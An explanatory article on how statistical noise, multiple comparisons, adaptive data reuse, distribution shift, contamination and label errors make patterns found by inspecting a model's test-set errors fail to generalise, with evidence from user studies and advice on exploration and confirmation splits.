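# Over-generalising from test-set inspection in machine learning

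## Scores and patterns in a test set, and how chance produces them

A developer or auditor runs a model on a set of labelled examples, notices that it does badly on some kind of example, and concludes that the model is weak there. This conclusion is sometimes right, but sometimes it over-generalises because the model did badly on those few examples by chance. In that case, another test set of the same size would have suggested a different weakness, or none. Telling these cases apart takes some elementary statistics.

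### Populations, samples and the splitting of data

A claim about a model nearly always covers more cases than anybody has checked. "This classifier recognises 80% of animals" is a claim about the photos people will upload next year as well as the ones on the developer's disk. The *population* is all the cases a claim is meant to cover, and the examples at hand are a *sample* from it. The population can be hard to define. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, contrast eligible American voters, from whom one can at least imagine drawing names at random, with spoken English sentences, where it is unclear what a random draw would mean. Test questions for language models are closer to the second case. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, deals with this by assuming that the questions in a test are random draws from an infinite, unseen "super-population" of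 similar questions.

Developers split their labelled examples into three sets before training. They fit the model to the *training set*, use a *validation set* to choose between models or settings, and hold back a *test set* to estimate how the chosen model will do on the population. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) calls this kind of split the "one simple trick" on which machine learning depends. The split is necessary because a model can memorise its training examples. *Dive into Deep Learning* (Zhang, Lipton and colleagues, 2021) points out that a program that stores every training example and looks up its label will be perfect on the training set but may do no better than guessing on new examples.

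People use the names "test set" and "validation set" loosely. In their textbook, Zhang and colleagues themselves treat the official test set of Fashion-MNIST, a standard collection of clothing images, as a validation set. *Held-out data* are examples that played no part in forming the claim being checked, whatever the file is called, so the same file can be held out for one claim and not for another.

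### What a score establishes

When a finished model is scored on an untouched test set drawn at random from the population, its chance of getting each example wrong equals its error rate on the population. The average score over many such test sets would therefore match the model's true accuracy. Statisticians call such a score *unbiased*.

A single score can still differ from the model's true accuracy. The usual measure of this uncertainty is the *standard error*, which for an accuracy p on n independent examples is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a model that scores 80% on 1,000 examples, it is about 1.3 percentage points. Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives a 95% *confidence interval*, here roughly 77.5% to 82.5%. The 95% means that if an analyst computed such an interval on each of many fresh test sets, about 95 in 100 of the intervals would contain the true accuracy.

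Halving the standard error of a test score takes four times as many examples. Zhang and colleagues calculate that estimating an error rate to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, takes around 10,000 examples in the worst case. They add that thousands of papers a year present improvements no larger than that as important. According to *evalci* (2026), a paper presenting software that adds error bars to evaluations, a two-point gap between language models on a few thousand questions is frequently within the noise.

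The formula also assumes that the examples are drawn independently, which is often untrue. DROP, a reading-comprehension test, has 9,622 questions but only 588 passages of text, and a model that misinterprets a passage tends to get several questions wrong. When Miller accounted for this grouping using results from Anthropic's models, the standard error on DROP rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

None of this matters to somebody who only wants to know how the model did on these particular questions. In its *New Report* (February 2026), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls performance on the fixed set of questions *benchmark accuracy* and performance on the wider universe of similar questions *generalized accuracy*. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy.

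### Fifty groups and no weakness

"The model is 80% accurate" is a score. "The model fails on photos taken in snow" is a *pattern claim*, a conclusion about how the model behaves on a *slice*, meaning some describable subset of the data. NIST's distinction applies to pattern claims too. If the model got 8 of the 20 snow photos wrong, that is a fact about the test set, but it doesn't establish whether the model would get 40% of all snow photos wrong, which the analyst normally wants to know.

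A claim about a pattern has weaker support than a score, partly because slices of the test set are small. For a model that is 80% accurate, the standard error is about 9 percentage points on 20 examples, seven times what it is on 1,000. The support is also weaker because the analyst may have chosen the slice, such as examples with snow, after noticing errors in it.

Suppose a model is 80% accurate on every kind of photo, so it has no weak spots, and its errors are independent of each other. The test set has 1,000 photos in 50 groups of 20 (snow, night, beaches, and so on). Each group should produce four errors on average. The table gives the chance of noticeably worse results.

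| Errors in a group of 20 | Chance for one group named in advance | Expected number of such groups among 50 | Chance of at least one among 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or more | 8.7% | 4.3 | 99% |
| 8 or more | 3.2% | 1.6 | 80% |
| 9 or more | 1.0% | 0.5 | 39% |
| 10 or more | 0.3% | 0.1 | 12% |

The second row matters most. Eight or more errors would be surprising in any particular group, but they are likely in at least one of the 50. Each group has a 0.968 chance of having fewer than eight errors, so the chance that all 50 do is 0.968^50, or about 20%. An analyst who scans the groups and picks the worst will therefore, four times in five, find one where the model appears to fail at least twice as often as expected. The analyst might then write "struggles with snow" in the report, think up a plausible reason (white backgrounds, low contrast) and send someone to collect more snow photos for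 training. But the model is no worse on snow, and twenty new snow photos would produce about four errors, like twenty new photos of anything else.

Chance is just as likely to make the model look good on a group as bad. There is a 44% chance that at least one group has no errors, and if that group happened to be beaches, someone could just as easily report that the model handles beaches very well.

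The example assumes that the photos are independent. If all 20 snow photos came from one afternoon and one camera, the model would tend to get them right or wrong together, as happens with questions about one DROP passage, and groups with extreme scores would turn up more often than the table indicates.

### Null hypotheses, p-values and power

The *null hypothesis* is the assumption that the suspected pattern is absent from the population. For the snow photos, it is that the model errs on 20% of them, as it does elsewhere. The *p-value* is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. For eight errors in 20, it is the 3.2% in the table. By convention, many researchers call a result "statistically significant" when the p-value is 5% or less, so the snow finding would count as significant.

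A p-value is calculated by assuming that the null hypothesis is true, so it is not the probability of that hypothesis. A p-value of 3% therefore does not mean there is a 97% chance that the weakness is real. In the example, that chance is zero by construction, yet the p-value is still 3%. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies covering more than 15,000 students, researchers, clinicians and statisticians, and found misunderstandings of this kind in every group.

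*Power* is the probability that a test detects a real pattern. Suppose the model got 40% of snow photos wrong in the population, double its usual error rate. A rule that flags any group of 20 with eight or more errors would catch this 58% of the time. If the true error rate on snow were 30%, the rule would catch it only 23% of the time. Groups of 20 therefore often hide real weaknesses, besides regularly suggesting false ones, so an unremarkable result on a small slice is poor evidence that the model has no problem with it.

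### Why it matters that the analyst looked first

The 3.2% is calculated correctly, but it applies only if the analyst decided to check snow before seeing any results. An analyst who chose snow because of the results would have reported night photos or beaches if the errors had fallen there, so 3.2% is the wrong figure in that case.

*The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) uses an XKCD cartoon about jelly beans and acne to show that if enough colours are tested, one will show a "significant" link by chance. Statisticians can correct for this when they know how many colours were tested. Correction is harder for someone reading through a model's errors, because they make up categories as they go and nobody records the ones that showed no pattern. Ten yes-or-no attributes of a photo (snow or no snow, day or night) already define 20 slices, and taking the attributes in pairs adds another 180. The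 person may formally test only one of these slices and sincerely believe that they made a single comparison.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, describe this as an implicit multiple-comparisons problem that reported significance levels do not capture. In their formal version, the average of any quantity fixed in advance is very likely to be close to its population average when measured on a random sample, but this guarantee no longer holds if the choice of quantity depends on the sample. In an extreme case, an analyst could define a slice as "the photos the model got wrong". The error rate on that slice is 100% in the test set, but this figure carries no information about new photos. An analyst who reads the failures and looks for a description that fits them is moving towards this extreme, and the more freely they can word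 the description, the closer they can get to it.

The p-value also assumes this condition, though users rarely notice. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, stress that the calculation depends on a set of assumptions about how the analyst worked, including that intermediate results did not determine which analyses to present. A small p-value means that the data would be unusual if *all* of those assumptions held. It does not show which of them, if any, failed. With the snow photos, the assumption about selection failed. Confidence intervals have the same weakness, because the 95% holds for a slice named beforehand but not for the worst of 50.

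The textbook advice, as Dwork and colleagues call it, is to collect fresh examples whenever the existing data have influenced the question. That is often costly, so people go back to the old examples instead. Consulting the same data again after earlier answers from it have shaped the next question or model is called *adaptive reuse*. It affects scores as well as patterns, because picking the best of many models on one test set tends to inflate the chosen model's score.

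### Three other reasons a result may not carry over

Chance can produce a false weakness even when nobody has made a mistake, as it did here with 1,000 photos that were a fair sample with correct labels. Test results also fail to carry over because of defects in the data, which need different remedies.

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the population the test set came from and the population the model is used on. Zhang and colleagues recall a startup that was developing a blood test for a disease mainly of older men. Blood from healthy older men was hard to get, so the company took its healthy samples from university students. A classifier could have separated the two groups almost perfectly by differences in age, hormone levels, diet or alcohol consumption, but it would have been of little use on real patients. A larger test set collected in the same way would have given the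 same excellent result. More data from the same source reduce the effect of chance, but they do not reduce a shift. Detecting a shift requires examples from the setting where people will use the model.

*Contamination* occurs when a model has trained on the test examples or their answers. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks taken from public code repositories, was for a time the standard measure of AI coding ability. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, could each reproduce the original human fix, or verbatim details of the problem statement, for some tasks. Like the effect of chance, the effect of contamination disappears on newly written examples. Unlike chance, contamination mostly raises the model's score, and a bigger test set doesn't help if the model has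 seen that one too. The usual defence is to keep the test data secret, and for this reason NIST (2026) has started a programme that tests volunteers' models on sequestered data.

The remaining defect is *wrong labels*, or wrong grading for tasks like programming. OpenAI had engineers review 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that one of its models did not reliably solve, and they found material flaws in 59.4% of them. One task's tests imported a function by a name that the task description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used any other name would fail. The 59.4% applies only to tasks chosen by looking at failures. The 82 flawed tasks make up about 16% of the full benchmark, and the audit did not cover the tasks outside the 138. OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, and then withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates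 that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken too. Some have tests so lax that incomplete solutions pass, so bad grading can raise a model's score as well as lower it.

Bad labels can produce a convincing pattern. If the grading has the same fault on every task of some type, the model will appear to fail consistently on that type, and new tasks graded the same way will seem to confirm it. Reading individual examples is a good way to find such faults. A reviewer who sees that a test requires a function name the task never mentions has found a fault in that task, and doesn't need to generalise from it.

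## How often people draw false conclusions from looking at data

Chance can easily make a model seem to have a weakness it doesn't have, but a careful person might notice that the pattern rests on a handful of examples and ignore it. Only a few experiments have measured how often such patterns mislead people. In those experiments, between about 20% and more than 60% of participants' conclusions were wrong, depending on the task.

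Experiments like these are rare because somebody has to check whether each conclusion is true. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) note that researchers who invent tools for finding a model's weaknesses have often judged them by describing what the images in each group a tool produced had in common. Most did not check whether the model also did badly on other images that fitted the description. In an analysis reported by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), Subramonyam and Hullman found a related problem with tools for visualising models. The people testing these tools were too often a few experts, many of whom had helped to design them.

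### How a belief about a model forms

In *What Did My AI Learn?* (2023), Cabrera, Ribeiro and colleagues treat inspecting a model as *sensemaking*, which means gradually building an explanation from scattered observations. *Set Visualizations for Comparing and Evaluating Machine Learning Models* (2025) lists the four steps of their framework: collecting examples and the model's outputs, sorting them into groups, forming hypotheses, and assessing those hypotheses.

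A developer with the snow photos would go through all four steps: looking through photos and predictions, noticing that several failures have snow in them, suspecting that snow confuses the model, and going back to the snowy photos to check. The last step will feel like a test, but those photos prompted the suspicion and could hardly have contradicted it.

Cabrera and colleagues used the framework to design AIFinnity, a system for analysing models that combine images and text. They asked ten data scientists to think aloud while using it to choose an image-captioning model. The workflow matched the way participants thought, and they used the system to discover and validate a variety of model behaviours. The study is useful evidence of how data scientists work but much weaker evidence of how often they are right, because a workflow can feel natural and still lead to patterns that don't hold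 on new examples.

### Describing where an image model fails

Johnson and colleagues come closest to measuring how often people are right when they draw conclusions from looking at data. They trained a small image-recognition network to detect objects in COCO, a large collection of everyday photos containing 91 kinds of object. They kept 75% of the photos for the test set so that there would be plenty of errors to look through.

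They then ran two *slice discovery algorithms*, Domino and PlaneSpot, on the test photos. These programs look for groups, or "slices", of similar images on which a model makes many errors. Each program represents every image as a list of numbers, so that similar images have similar numbers, and then clusters the images using both these numbers and the model's mistakes. Ideally, a person can then recognise what the images in a cluster share. As a baseline, the researchers also made slices by sampling the model's errors at random, which imitates a developer browsing through the mistakes.

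Each of the three methods supplied four slices for each of five objects (airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli), making 60 slices. The 15 participants were computer science students who had taken a graduate course in machine learning or a related field, or had practical experience. Each saw 12 slices without knowing which method had produced them. For context, participants first saw 40 random images of the object and the model's average accuracy on it. For each slice, they then saw 20 images with red borders around the model's errors, described a group on which the model underperforms, and ticked the images that fitted the description.

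This produced 180 descriptions, which the researchers then checked. For "broccoli on pizza", for example, they searched the broccoli photos for likely matches using CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a piece of text, and confirmed up to 40 matches by hand. The description counted as correct if the model's accuracy on the matching photos was at least 20 percentage points lower than on broccoli photos in general. The researchers dropped 44 descriptions because they found fewer than 15 matching photos for each, which left 136.

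Of those 136 descriptions, 70 were correct, or 51%.

| What the participant was looking at | Correct descriptions | Standard error (points) | Images fitting the description, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 6.7 | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot slices | 49% | 7.9 | 12.8 |
| Domino slices | 73% | 6.8 | 12.9 |

Only the difference in correctness between Domino and random errors was statistically significant.

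By this standard, people who read a random selection of errors and wrote down the pattern they saw were wrong about 65% of the time. This is the most useful number in the study, because reading a pile of errors is what many developers do. However, it probably overstates how often people volunteer a false pattern. Participants had to describe every slice, including slices with no visible theme, while a developer faced with 20 unrelated errors doesn't have to describe a pattern at all.

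The standard for a "correct" description is also strict. A model that does 15 points worse on images of broccoli on pizza has a weakness there, but the researchers still count the description as wrong. A lower threshold would let more descriptions pass. When the researchers varied the threshold, the three methods ranked in the same order and Domino always beat random errors by a significant margin, so the comparison between methods is more reliable than any single percentage.

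The check also used small samples. With 15 to 40 matching photos, the standard error of the model's accuracy on a group is roughly 7 to 13 points, so some groups with a true gap of 10 points will have passed and some with a gap of 30 will have failed. The 44 descriptions that the researchers dropped probably concerned rare kinds of photo, where chance is most likely to mislead people, so leaving them out may have made the participants seem more accurate than they were.

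We also cannot tell from the 35% how much the participants learned from the errors they saw, because no group in the study worked without seeing any. Somebody might guess from general knowledge that the model misses giraffes that are far away or half hidden, and such a guess could easily be right.

### Why a good description can still be false

Participants found the algorithms' slices easier to describe than random errors, and their descriptions fitted more of the images. Johnson and colleagues found no significant association between how many images a description fitted and whether it was correct (the correlation was 0.06), though it would be natural to trust a description more when it fits nearly all of them. Of the descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions of algorithm-made slices.

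Their explanation is that an algorithm built to find errors may show an unrepresentative part of each group. Suppose the model misses 25% of all giraffes, whether or not they are among trees. If the test set has 200 photos of giraffes among trees, the model will miss about 50 of them. An algorithm that searches for similar images with many errors could fill a slice with 15 of the misses and 5 of the successes. The reader sees 20 giraffes among trees with a 75% failure rate and describes the slice as "giraffes among trees". That description fits every image in the slice, but the model is no worse on giraffes among trees than on other giraffes.

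Johnson and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis, but it follows quite directly from the algorithms' purpose. Although the model had never trained on these photos, the algorithms had already searched them for errors, so the photos in a slice were not held-out data for testing a claim about where the model fails.

The descriptions also varied between participants. Three participants saw each slice, and all three described the same group for only 25% of the algorithms' slices. For 30%, they gave three different descriptions. For example, all three described one PlaneSpot slice as "broccoli on pizza", but each described another differently.

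Disagreement means that 20 images typically support more than one description, and the reader picks one. It does not prove that anyone was wrong, since a model can be weak on several overlapping groups at once. Johnson and colleagues suggest making use of the variation by having a team discuss several candidate descriptions of the same slice. That seems a sensible way to collect ideas, but the team still has to check whether the description it agrees on is true. Some participants evidently saw the need for such a check. One wanted to retrieve other images from the dataset to "see how good my label (hypothesis) was".

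### Charts for which the truth is known

Johnson and colleagues had to estimate the truth from a few dozen photos per description. Researchers can avoid this by generating the data themselves. Zgraggen, Zhao and colleagues did so in *Investigating the Effect of the Multiple Comparisons Problem in Visual Analysis* (2018), which studied people exploring tables of data with an interactive charting tool. The mental task was similar to inspecting a model, because participants looked at many subsets of a sample and reported what seemed to be true in general.

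The data described either sleep habits or shopping, and a typical claim was that people over 55 sleep less on average than younger people. The researchers decided which attributes were related and generated everything else independently, so any other relationship a participant saw was noise. For claims that this did not settle, such as a difference between two averages, they checked against 100 million records generated by the same process. More than 60% of the insights participants reported were false.

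Most of the mistakes were patterns that participants saw where none existed. Garg and Wang (2022) describe the study in detail in *Human-in-the-loop Data Analytics*, a set of slides for a graduate course, and put the share of false discoveries at nearly 75%. They also report that the participants were university students, and that neither a background in statistics nor experience with charts correlated significantly with accuracy. Professional experience may still help, since the participants were mostly novices, but a statistics course evidently did little to prevent mistakes.

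The rate of false conclusions also depends on how many real patterns there are to find. In the sleep data, the researchers built five relationships into ten attributes. Ten attributes can be paired in 45 ways, so about nine pairs in ten had no relationship, and random claims about pairs would nearly always have been wrong. Real models have weaknesses, often many. If real patterns are more common in a model's errors than in this data, a smaller share of the reported patterns will be false, even if people are no better at telling real patterns from noise.

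Zgraggen and colleagues also reconstructed the comparisons that participants made but did not report, which usually go unrecorded. They used video, audio, eye-tracking and the participants' own commentary on recordings of their sessions. Garg and Wang give the averages as about 5.5 reported insights and 22 unreported comparisons per person, so a participant's notes would have shown only about a fifth of the search.

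With this record, the researchers could try three ways of checking the insights afterwards, each using a 5% significance level. They measured the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of reported patterns that are not real.

| How the insights were checked | False discovery rate |
|---|---|
| Significance test on the data already explored | 11% |
| Significance test on newly generated data | 4.6% |
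| Test on the explored data, with a correction that counts every comparison | 6% |

The first check cut the share of false insights from over 60% to 11% without using any new data. At most 40 of every 100 reported insights were true, so if 11% of those that passed the test were false, no more than about five false insights of every 100 reported can have passed. Nearly all of the false insights would therefore have failed an ordinary test on the same data that suggested them. The participants' main mistake was to see a difference between two bars on a chart and not ask whether it was larger than noise would produce.

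The remaining gap, between 11% and about 5%, comes from searching and grows with the size of the search. The snow photos from the previous section would pass an ordinary test because whoever chose them picked the worst of 50 groups. An analyst who searches hundreds of slices should therefore not expect an ordinary test on the same data to help as much as it did here.

Counting every comparison worked almost as well as collecting new data, which is encouraging for people who cannot get more. But to count the comparisons, the researchers needed eye-tracking and a second viewing of each session. Checking conclusions on new data does not require anyone to remember what they looked at.

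### Whether incentives and better displays help

Sarma, Pu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Odds and Insights* that the students had no reason to be careful, because the researchers asked them for observations and set no penalty for being wrong. They point to a study by Battle and Heer in which the error rate was much lower, at about 20% of answers. Participants in that study used Tableau, a commercial charting program, to answer specific questions, such as which of four parts of an aircraft appear to suffer the most damage. Battle and Heer called these participants "cautious analysts".

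However, the two figures measure different things. People choosing from four answers have less room to invent a finding than people writing their own. The aircraft question also seems to be about the records in the dataset, so a participant could answer it by reading the chart correctly, without generalising to a population. Zgraggen and colleagues' experiment is the more relevant guide to what happens when people browse data freely and report what they find.

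Sarma and colleagues ran an experiment to see whether people become more careful when they are penalised for mistakes. They recruited 180 people online to play a manager deciding which sales regions were profitable. Each region had 200 stores, but participants saw the profits of only 20. In each of 30 rounds they judged 12, 16 or 20 regions displayed together. About 70% of the regions were not in fact profitable.

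Participants earned 50 points for correctly marking a region as profitable and 10 for leaving an unprofitable one unmarked. They lost 150 points for marking an unprofitable region and 40 for missing a profitable one, so it took three correct discoveries to offset one false one. Participants who scored well enough received a cash bonus. All participants also had five practice rounds with detailed feedback, which is more training in telling signal from noise than most people get.

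The researchers split the participants into three groups of 60. One group saw the individual stores as dots, another saw the average profit with a 50% confidence interval, and the third saw a curve showing how plausible each value of the average was.

For comparison, the researchers calculated how well two mechanical rules would do. The uncorrected rule tested each region separately, with a 25% chance of classing an unprofitable region as profitable. The other rule applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard correction that becomes stricter when there are many comparisons.

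People who saw only the dots made more false discoveries than the uncorrected rule. People who saw intervals or curves made fewer, though still more than the corrected rule. In a round with 20 regions, about 14 would be unprofitable, and the uncorrected rule would mark an average of 3.5 of those as profitable. Participants who saw intervals marked about 2.8 on average, and those who saw curves marked about 2.6. In all three groups, more than 25% of the regions that people marked as profitable were unprofitable, which was above the rate the payments were meant to encourage.

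A display of uncertainty helped people to be more cautious than they would have been if they had ignored the number of comparisons completely. But they did not become noticeably stricter as the number of regions rose, so their caution seems to have been general. With intervals, the chance that a given decision was a false positive was 14.8% for 12 regions and 14.2% for 20. With curves, it rose from 10.4% to 13.2%.

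False conclusions were easier to avoid in this experiment than in model inspection. All the comparisons were on the screen at once, so anyone could count them, and the question about each region was fixed in advance. A developer reading misclassified photos has neither advantage. The photos are also more like the dots than the intervals, because 20 pictures don't show how uncertain the failure rate is. According to Stanford HAI, Hullman warns that a common kind of scatter plot, which places similar items close together, shows clusters well when they exist but can also imply structure that isn't in the data.

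### Prior beliefs and confirmation bias

In these experiments, people mostly erred by believing the data too readily. Their existing beliefs can protect them from this. In *Trust Your Gut*, Koonchanok, Papka and Reda (2024) asked people about everyday relationships, such as the one between time on social media and hours of sleep. Participants set one slider to the relationship they expected and another to their confidence. They then saw a random sample of 7, 15 or 30 data points and set the sliders again.

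The researchers compared these answers with those of Bayesian models, which combine a starting belief with data according to the rules of probability. People were less accurate overall and were overconfident. But when an extreme sample misrepresented the true relationship, people were more accurate than the models. They apparently found the data implausible and discounted them. A Bayesian model that began with the participant's own belief did not discount the data enough.

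This suggests that experienced analysts may be right to discount a strange result from 15 examples. But Koonchanok and colleagues set the "true" relationships in the experiment by averaging the beliefs of 61 crowd workers, so the conventional view was correct by design and people who stuck to it did well.

Common sense about a subject can mislead people about a model's errors. A person may expect snow to cause difficulty when it causes none for the classifier. *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026) therefore distinguishes knowledge of the subject from knowledge of the model's errors. In this experiment, people work with a model that predicts demand for bikes. To show that they recognise a weakness, participants have to pick, from six options, the range of values in which the model makes a substantial error. The researchers took the answers from the model's actual errors,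 so general beliefs about bike demand are not enough to answer correctly.

Prior beliefs do harm when they lead a person to look for or accept mainly the evidence that supports them, a tendency called *confirmation bias*. An analyst who suspects that snow causes a model's errors will probably search for snowy failures, find some, and feel more confident, even though a model that errs on 20% of inputs in all weather would also have snowy failures. Software can encourage this habit. Johnson and colleagues observe that most tools for checking a hypothesis about a model prioritise examples similar to those that support it. They suggest retrieving counter-examples instead, which they expect would help against confirmation bias, though they did not test this.

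Some evidence suggests that people change their minds when they can easily look further. In a user study in *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), eight participants tried to work out which event triggered a fault in an agent, a program that had learned its behaviour by trial and error. After forming a hypothesis, they could use an interface called ASQ-IT to request video clips of the agent in situations they chose. Six revised their hypothesis after watching the clips, and four of those six reached a better answer. The other two were confident in their first idea and kept it. Eight people are too few to estimate how often people revise their hypotheses in general.

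Recording expectations before seeing a chart also seems to reduce false discoveries, as Koonchanok, Tawde and colleagues (2023) found in *Visual Belief Elicitation Reduces the Incidence of False Discovery*. An analyst who has already written "no difference between snow and other photos" can check the result against that expectation, and is more likely to ask whether eight errors in 20 photos are enough to overturn it.

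## What to set aside and which examples to read

An analyst who has already read every photo has nothing left on which to test a suspicion about snow. The test needs unread data, so someone has to set them aside before the reading starts. The *exploration set* is the part of the data that the analyst reads to form pattern claims. The *confirmation set* is the unread part on which the analyst later tests them. A sensible order of work is:

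1. Write down which population the claims will cover, and check that the data came from it.
2. Group the examples that belong together, such as near-duplicates or photos from one camera.
3. Assign whole groups at random to the exploration set or the confirmation set.
4. Store the confirmation set where nobody will browse it.
5. Choose how to pick examples from the exploration set, and record the chance each one had of selection.

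### Eyeball and Blackbox sets

Andrew Ng's *Machine Learning Yearning* (2022), a practical guide for engineering teams, recommends a split of this kind for the validation set, which Ng calls the "dev set". Suppose a team has 5,000 validation examples and its model gets 20% of them wrong. Reading all 1,000 errors would take a long time, so the team picks 500 examples at random, which should include about 100 errors. Ng calls these 500 examples the *Eyeball* set. The other 4,500 are the *Blackbox* set, which the team uses only to compute scores automatically.

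The team will overfit the Eyeball set faster than the Blackbox set because it knows the Eyeball examples and designs its fixes with them in mind. If the error rate falls from 20% to 12% on the Eyeball set but only to 17% on the Blackbox set, some of the fixes probably help only on the 500 examples that people read. Ng recommends making a new Eyeball set from Blackbox examples or newly labelled data.

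With sets of these sizes and an error rate near 20%, chance alone will often produce a gap of two or three points. A gap would have to be about 3.7 points or more to be significant at the 5% level.

Many false beliefs also produce no gap, because the gap appears only when somebody changes the model to suit the Eyeball examples. An auditor of a finished model changes nothing, so no gap will appear however many false patterns the auditor reports. A developer who wrongly blames snow and adds snow photos to the training data may not see a gap either, since the extra photos may not change performance on either set.

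The Blackbox set can serve as a confirmation set for pattern claims, because nobody read it to choose the slices. Its overall score is less trustworthy, since Ng's teams also use it to tune settings and choose between models. Ng keeps a separate test set for the final score. A team may track its progress on that set every week or month, but may not base any decision on it, even whether to return to last week's system.

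### Lock boxes and blind analysis

Hosseini, Powell and colleagues (2020), in *I tried a bunch of things*, propose a stricter rule for research on brain data. Researchers set some data aside at the start in what the paper calls a *lock box*, finish every choice about the analysis, open the box once, and publish the result alongside their other results. If the result disappoints them, they may try a new analysis, but they have to refill the box with new data, not reshuffled old data.

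They tested the idea on EEG recordings from 24 people who had been watching for one or two digits in a stream of letters. They shuffled the labels so there was nothing for a program to learn. Then they tried 40 classifier settings on half of the people, kept the best, and ran it on the other half, the lock box. They repeated this 1,000 times. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing, the winning settings averaged 0.516 on the data used to choose them and 0.500 on the lock box.

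In a second simulation, a program spent 400 rounds adjusting how much weight the classifier gave to each of 64 frequency bands. All 16 runs ended with a statistically significant result on the data used for the adjustments. Only one of the 16 lock boxes gave a significant result, which is about what a 5% test should produce by chance. Both simulations used cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on one part of the data and tests on another. Cross-validation doesn't prevent the problem when its results guide the next adjustment, although many people believe it does.

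A lock box detects overfitting but doesn't prevent it. *Blind analysis*, which Hosseini and colleagues take from particle physics, tries to prevent it by hiding the result of interest while researchers make choices about the analysis. For example, they might scramble the labels, add an artificial signal to some recordings, tune the analysis until it detects that signal, and only then restore the real labels. This lets them use all their data. But they can't see how well the analysis predicts what they care about while tuning it, so they may end up with a poor one.

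Hosseini and colleagues recommend a lock box, preferably a large one, when people do some of the tuning by hand. Reading a model's errors is a form of hand tuning. An analyst can also borrow from blind analysis by having someone tag every photo as day or night, snow or no snow, before seeing which ones the model got wrong. Then nobody can count a photo taken at dusk as "night" only because the model failed on it. The analyst can still scan 50 tags afterwards and report the worst.

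Some medical researchers already use lock boxes. *A preregistered, open pipeline for early cerebral palsy risk assessment* describes a model that estimates an infant's risk from video. Its developers set aside 186 infants at random before any modelling and opened their data only after publicly registering every feature, processing step and algorithm. The model scored 0.77 on the lock box (0.5 is guessing), close to its cross-validation score. The close match is reassuring, although only 19 of the 186 infants were in the at-risk group, so the lock-box score is uncertain by roughly 0.13 either way.

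### How large each part should be

In the part of the data that people read, the number of errors matters more than the number of examples. By Ng's rule of thumb, 10 errors are very few, 20 give a rough sense of the main problems, 50 a good sense and 100 a very good one. A model with a 5% error rate needs an exploration set of about 2,000 examples to supply 100 errors. These figures come from experience, not from an experiment, and Ng means them for tasks that people do well. People who can't do the task will struggle to see why the model failed, so reading its errors helps less.

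The size of the confirmation set depends on the rarest slice anyone is likely to make a claim about. With 20 snow photos, the chance of detecting a doubled error rate on snow was only 58%. With 50, a test at the 5% level would detect it 90% of the time. If one photo in 50 shows snow, a confirmation set needs 2,500 photos to include 50 snow photos. If the true error rate on snow were 30% instead of 40%, a test on 50 snow photos would detect the increase only 43% of the time.

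Many teams don't have 2,500 photos to set aside. It may be less work to wait until someone makes a claim about snow, then collect 50 new snow photos to test it. When data are very scarce, Ng would rather read all the examples than split them into two parts too small to be useful, and accepts a greater risk of overfitting. That is reasonable for a team deciding what to work on next, but any pattern it finds is only a suspicion until the team checks it on new examples.

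### Keeping related examples on one side

Suppose all 20 snow photos came from one camera on one foggy afternoon, and the model got eight of them wrong because of the fog. A random split would put about ten of these photos, with about four errors, in each of the exploration and confirmation sets. The analyst would notice the pattern in the first set, find it again in the second, and report that the model is weak on snow, even though nobody has tested it on snow photos from another camera or a clear day.

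*Machine learning for medical imaging* explains that when scans of one person appear in both the training and test data, the model can learn to recognise the patient instead of the disease, and its test score will be misleadingly high. Someone who reads half the examples can make the same mistake by learning the peculiarities of one hospital or user and then finding them again in the unread half.

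The remedy is to split the data by the largest unit that the examples share, such as the patient rather than the scan, the passage rather than the question, or the conversation rather than the message. Identifying that unit may take someone who knows how the data was produced. *Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models*, a paper on brain imaging, gives the example of datasets that include members of the same family, which an outsider might not suspect.

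The shared unit can also be a time period. A team that reads January's conversations and holds back February's can check whether a pattern outlasts January's news stories and software bugs. But if the pattern disappears, the team won't know whether it was a coincidence or users changed.

Even after the data are split by group, 50 snow photos from two cameras in a confirmation set are closer to two independent observations of snow than to 50.

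### Ways of choosing what to read

The analyst rarely reads the whole exploration set, and how they pick examples from it limits what they can conclude.

| What the analyst reads | What it is good for | What it cannot support |
|---|---|---|
| A uniform random sample | Estimating how common something is; meeting problems nobody expected | A claim that a rare failure never happens |
| A fixed number from each named group (a stratified sample) | Comparing groups, including rare ones | Overall rates, without weights; anything about groups nobody named |
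| Errors only | Listing kinds of failure, finding faulty labels, deciding what to fix first | A claim that the model is worse on some kind of example |
| The highest-scoring examples | Forming a first guess about what drives a score | Claims about ordinary scores or other datasets |
| Examples similar to a known failure | Collecting cases and sharpening a description | A claim about how common the failure is |
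| Deliberate counter-examples | Refuting a claim or narrowing it | A claim about how often the model fails |

A uniform sample is the safest default, but it is inefficient for studying anything rare. If a failure occurs in 1% of cases, someone who reads 100 random examples has a 37% chance of missing it. If 2% of the photos in a set show snow, a random sample of 100 would include about two of them. A stratified sample of the same size could include 20, but only if someone thought to sample for snow beforehand.

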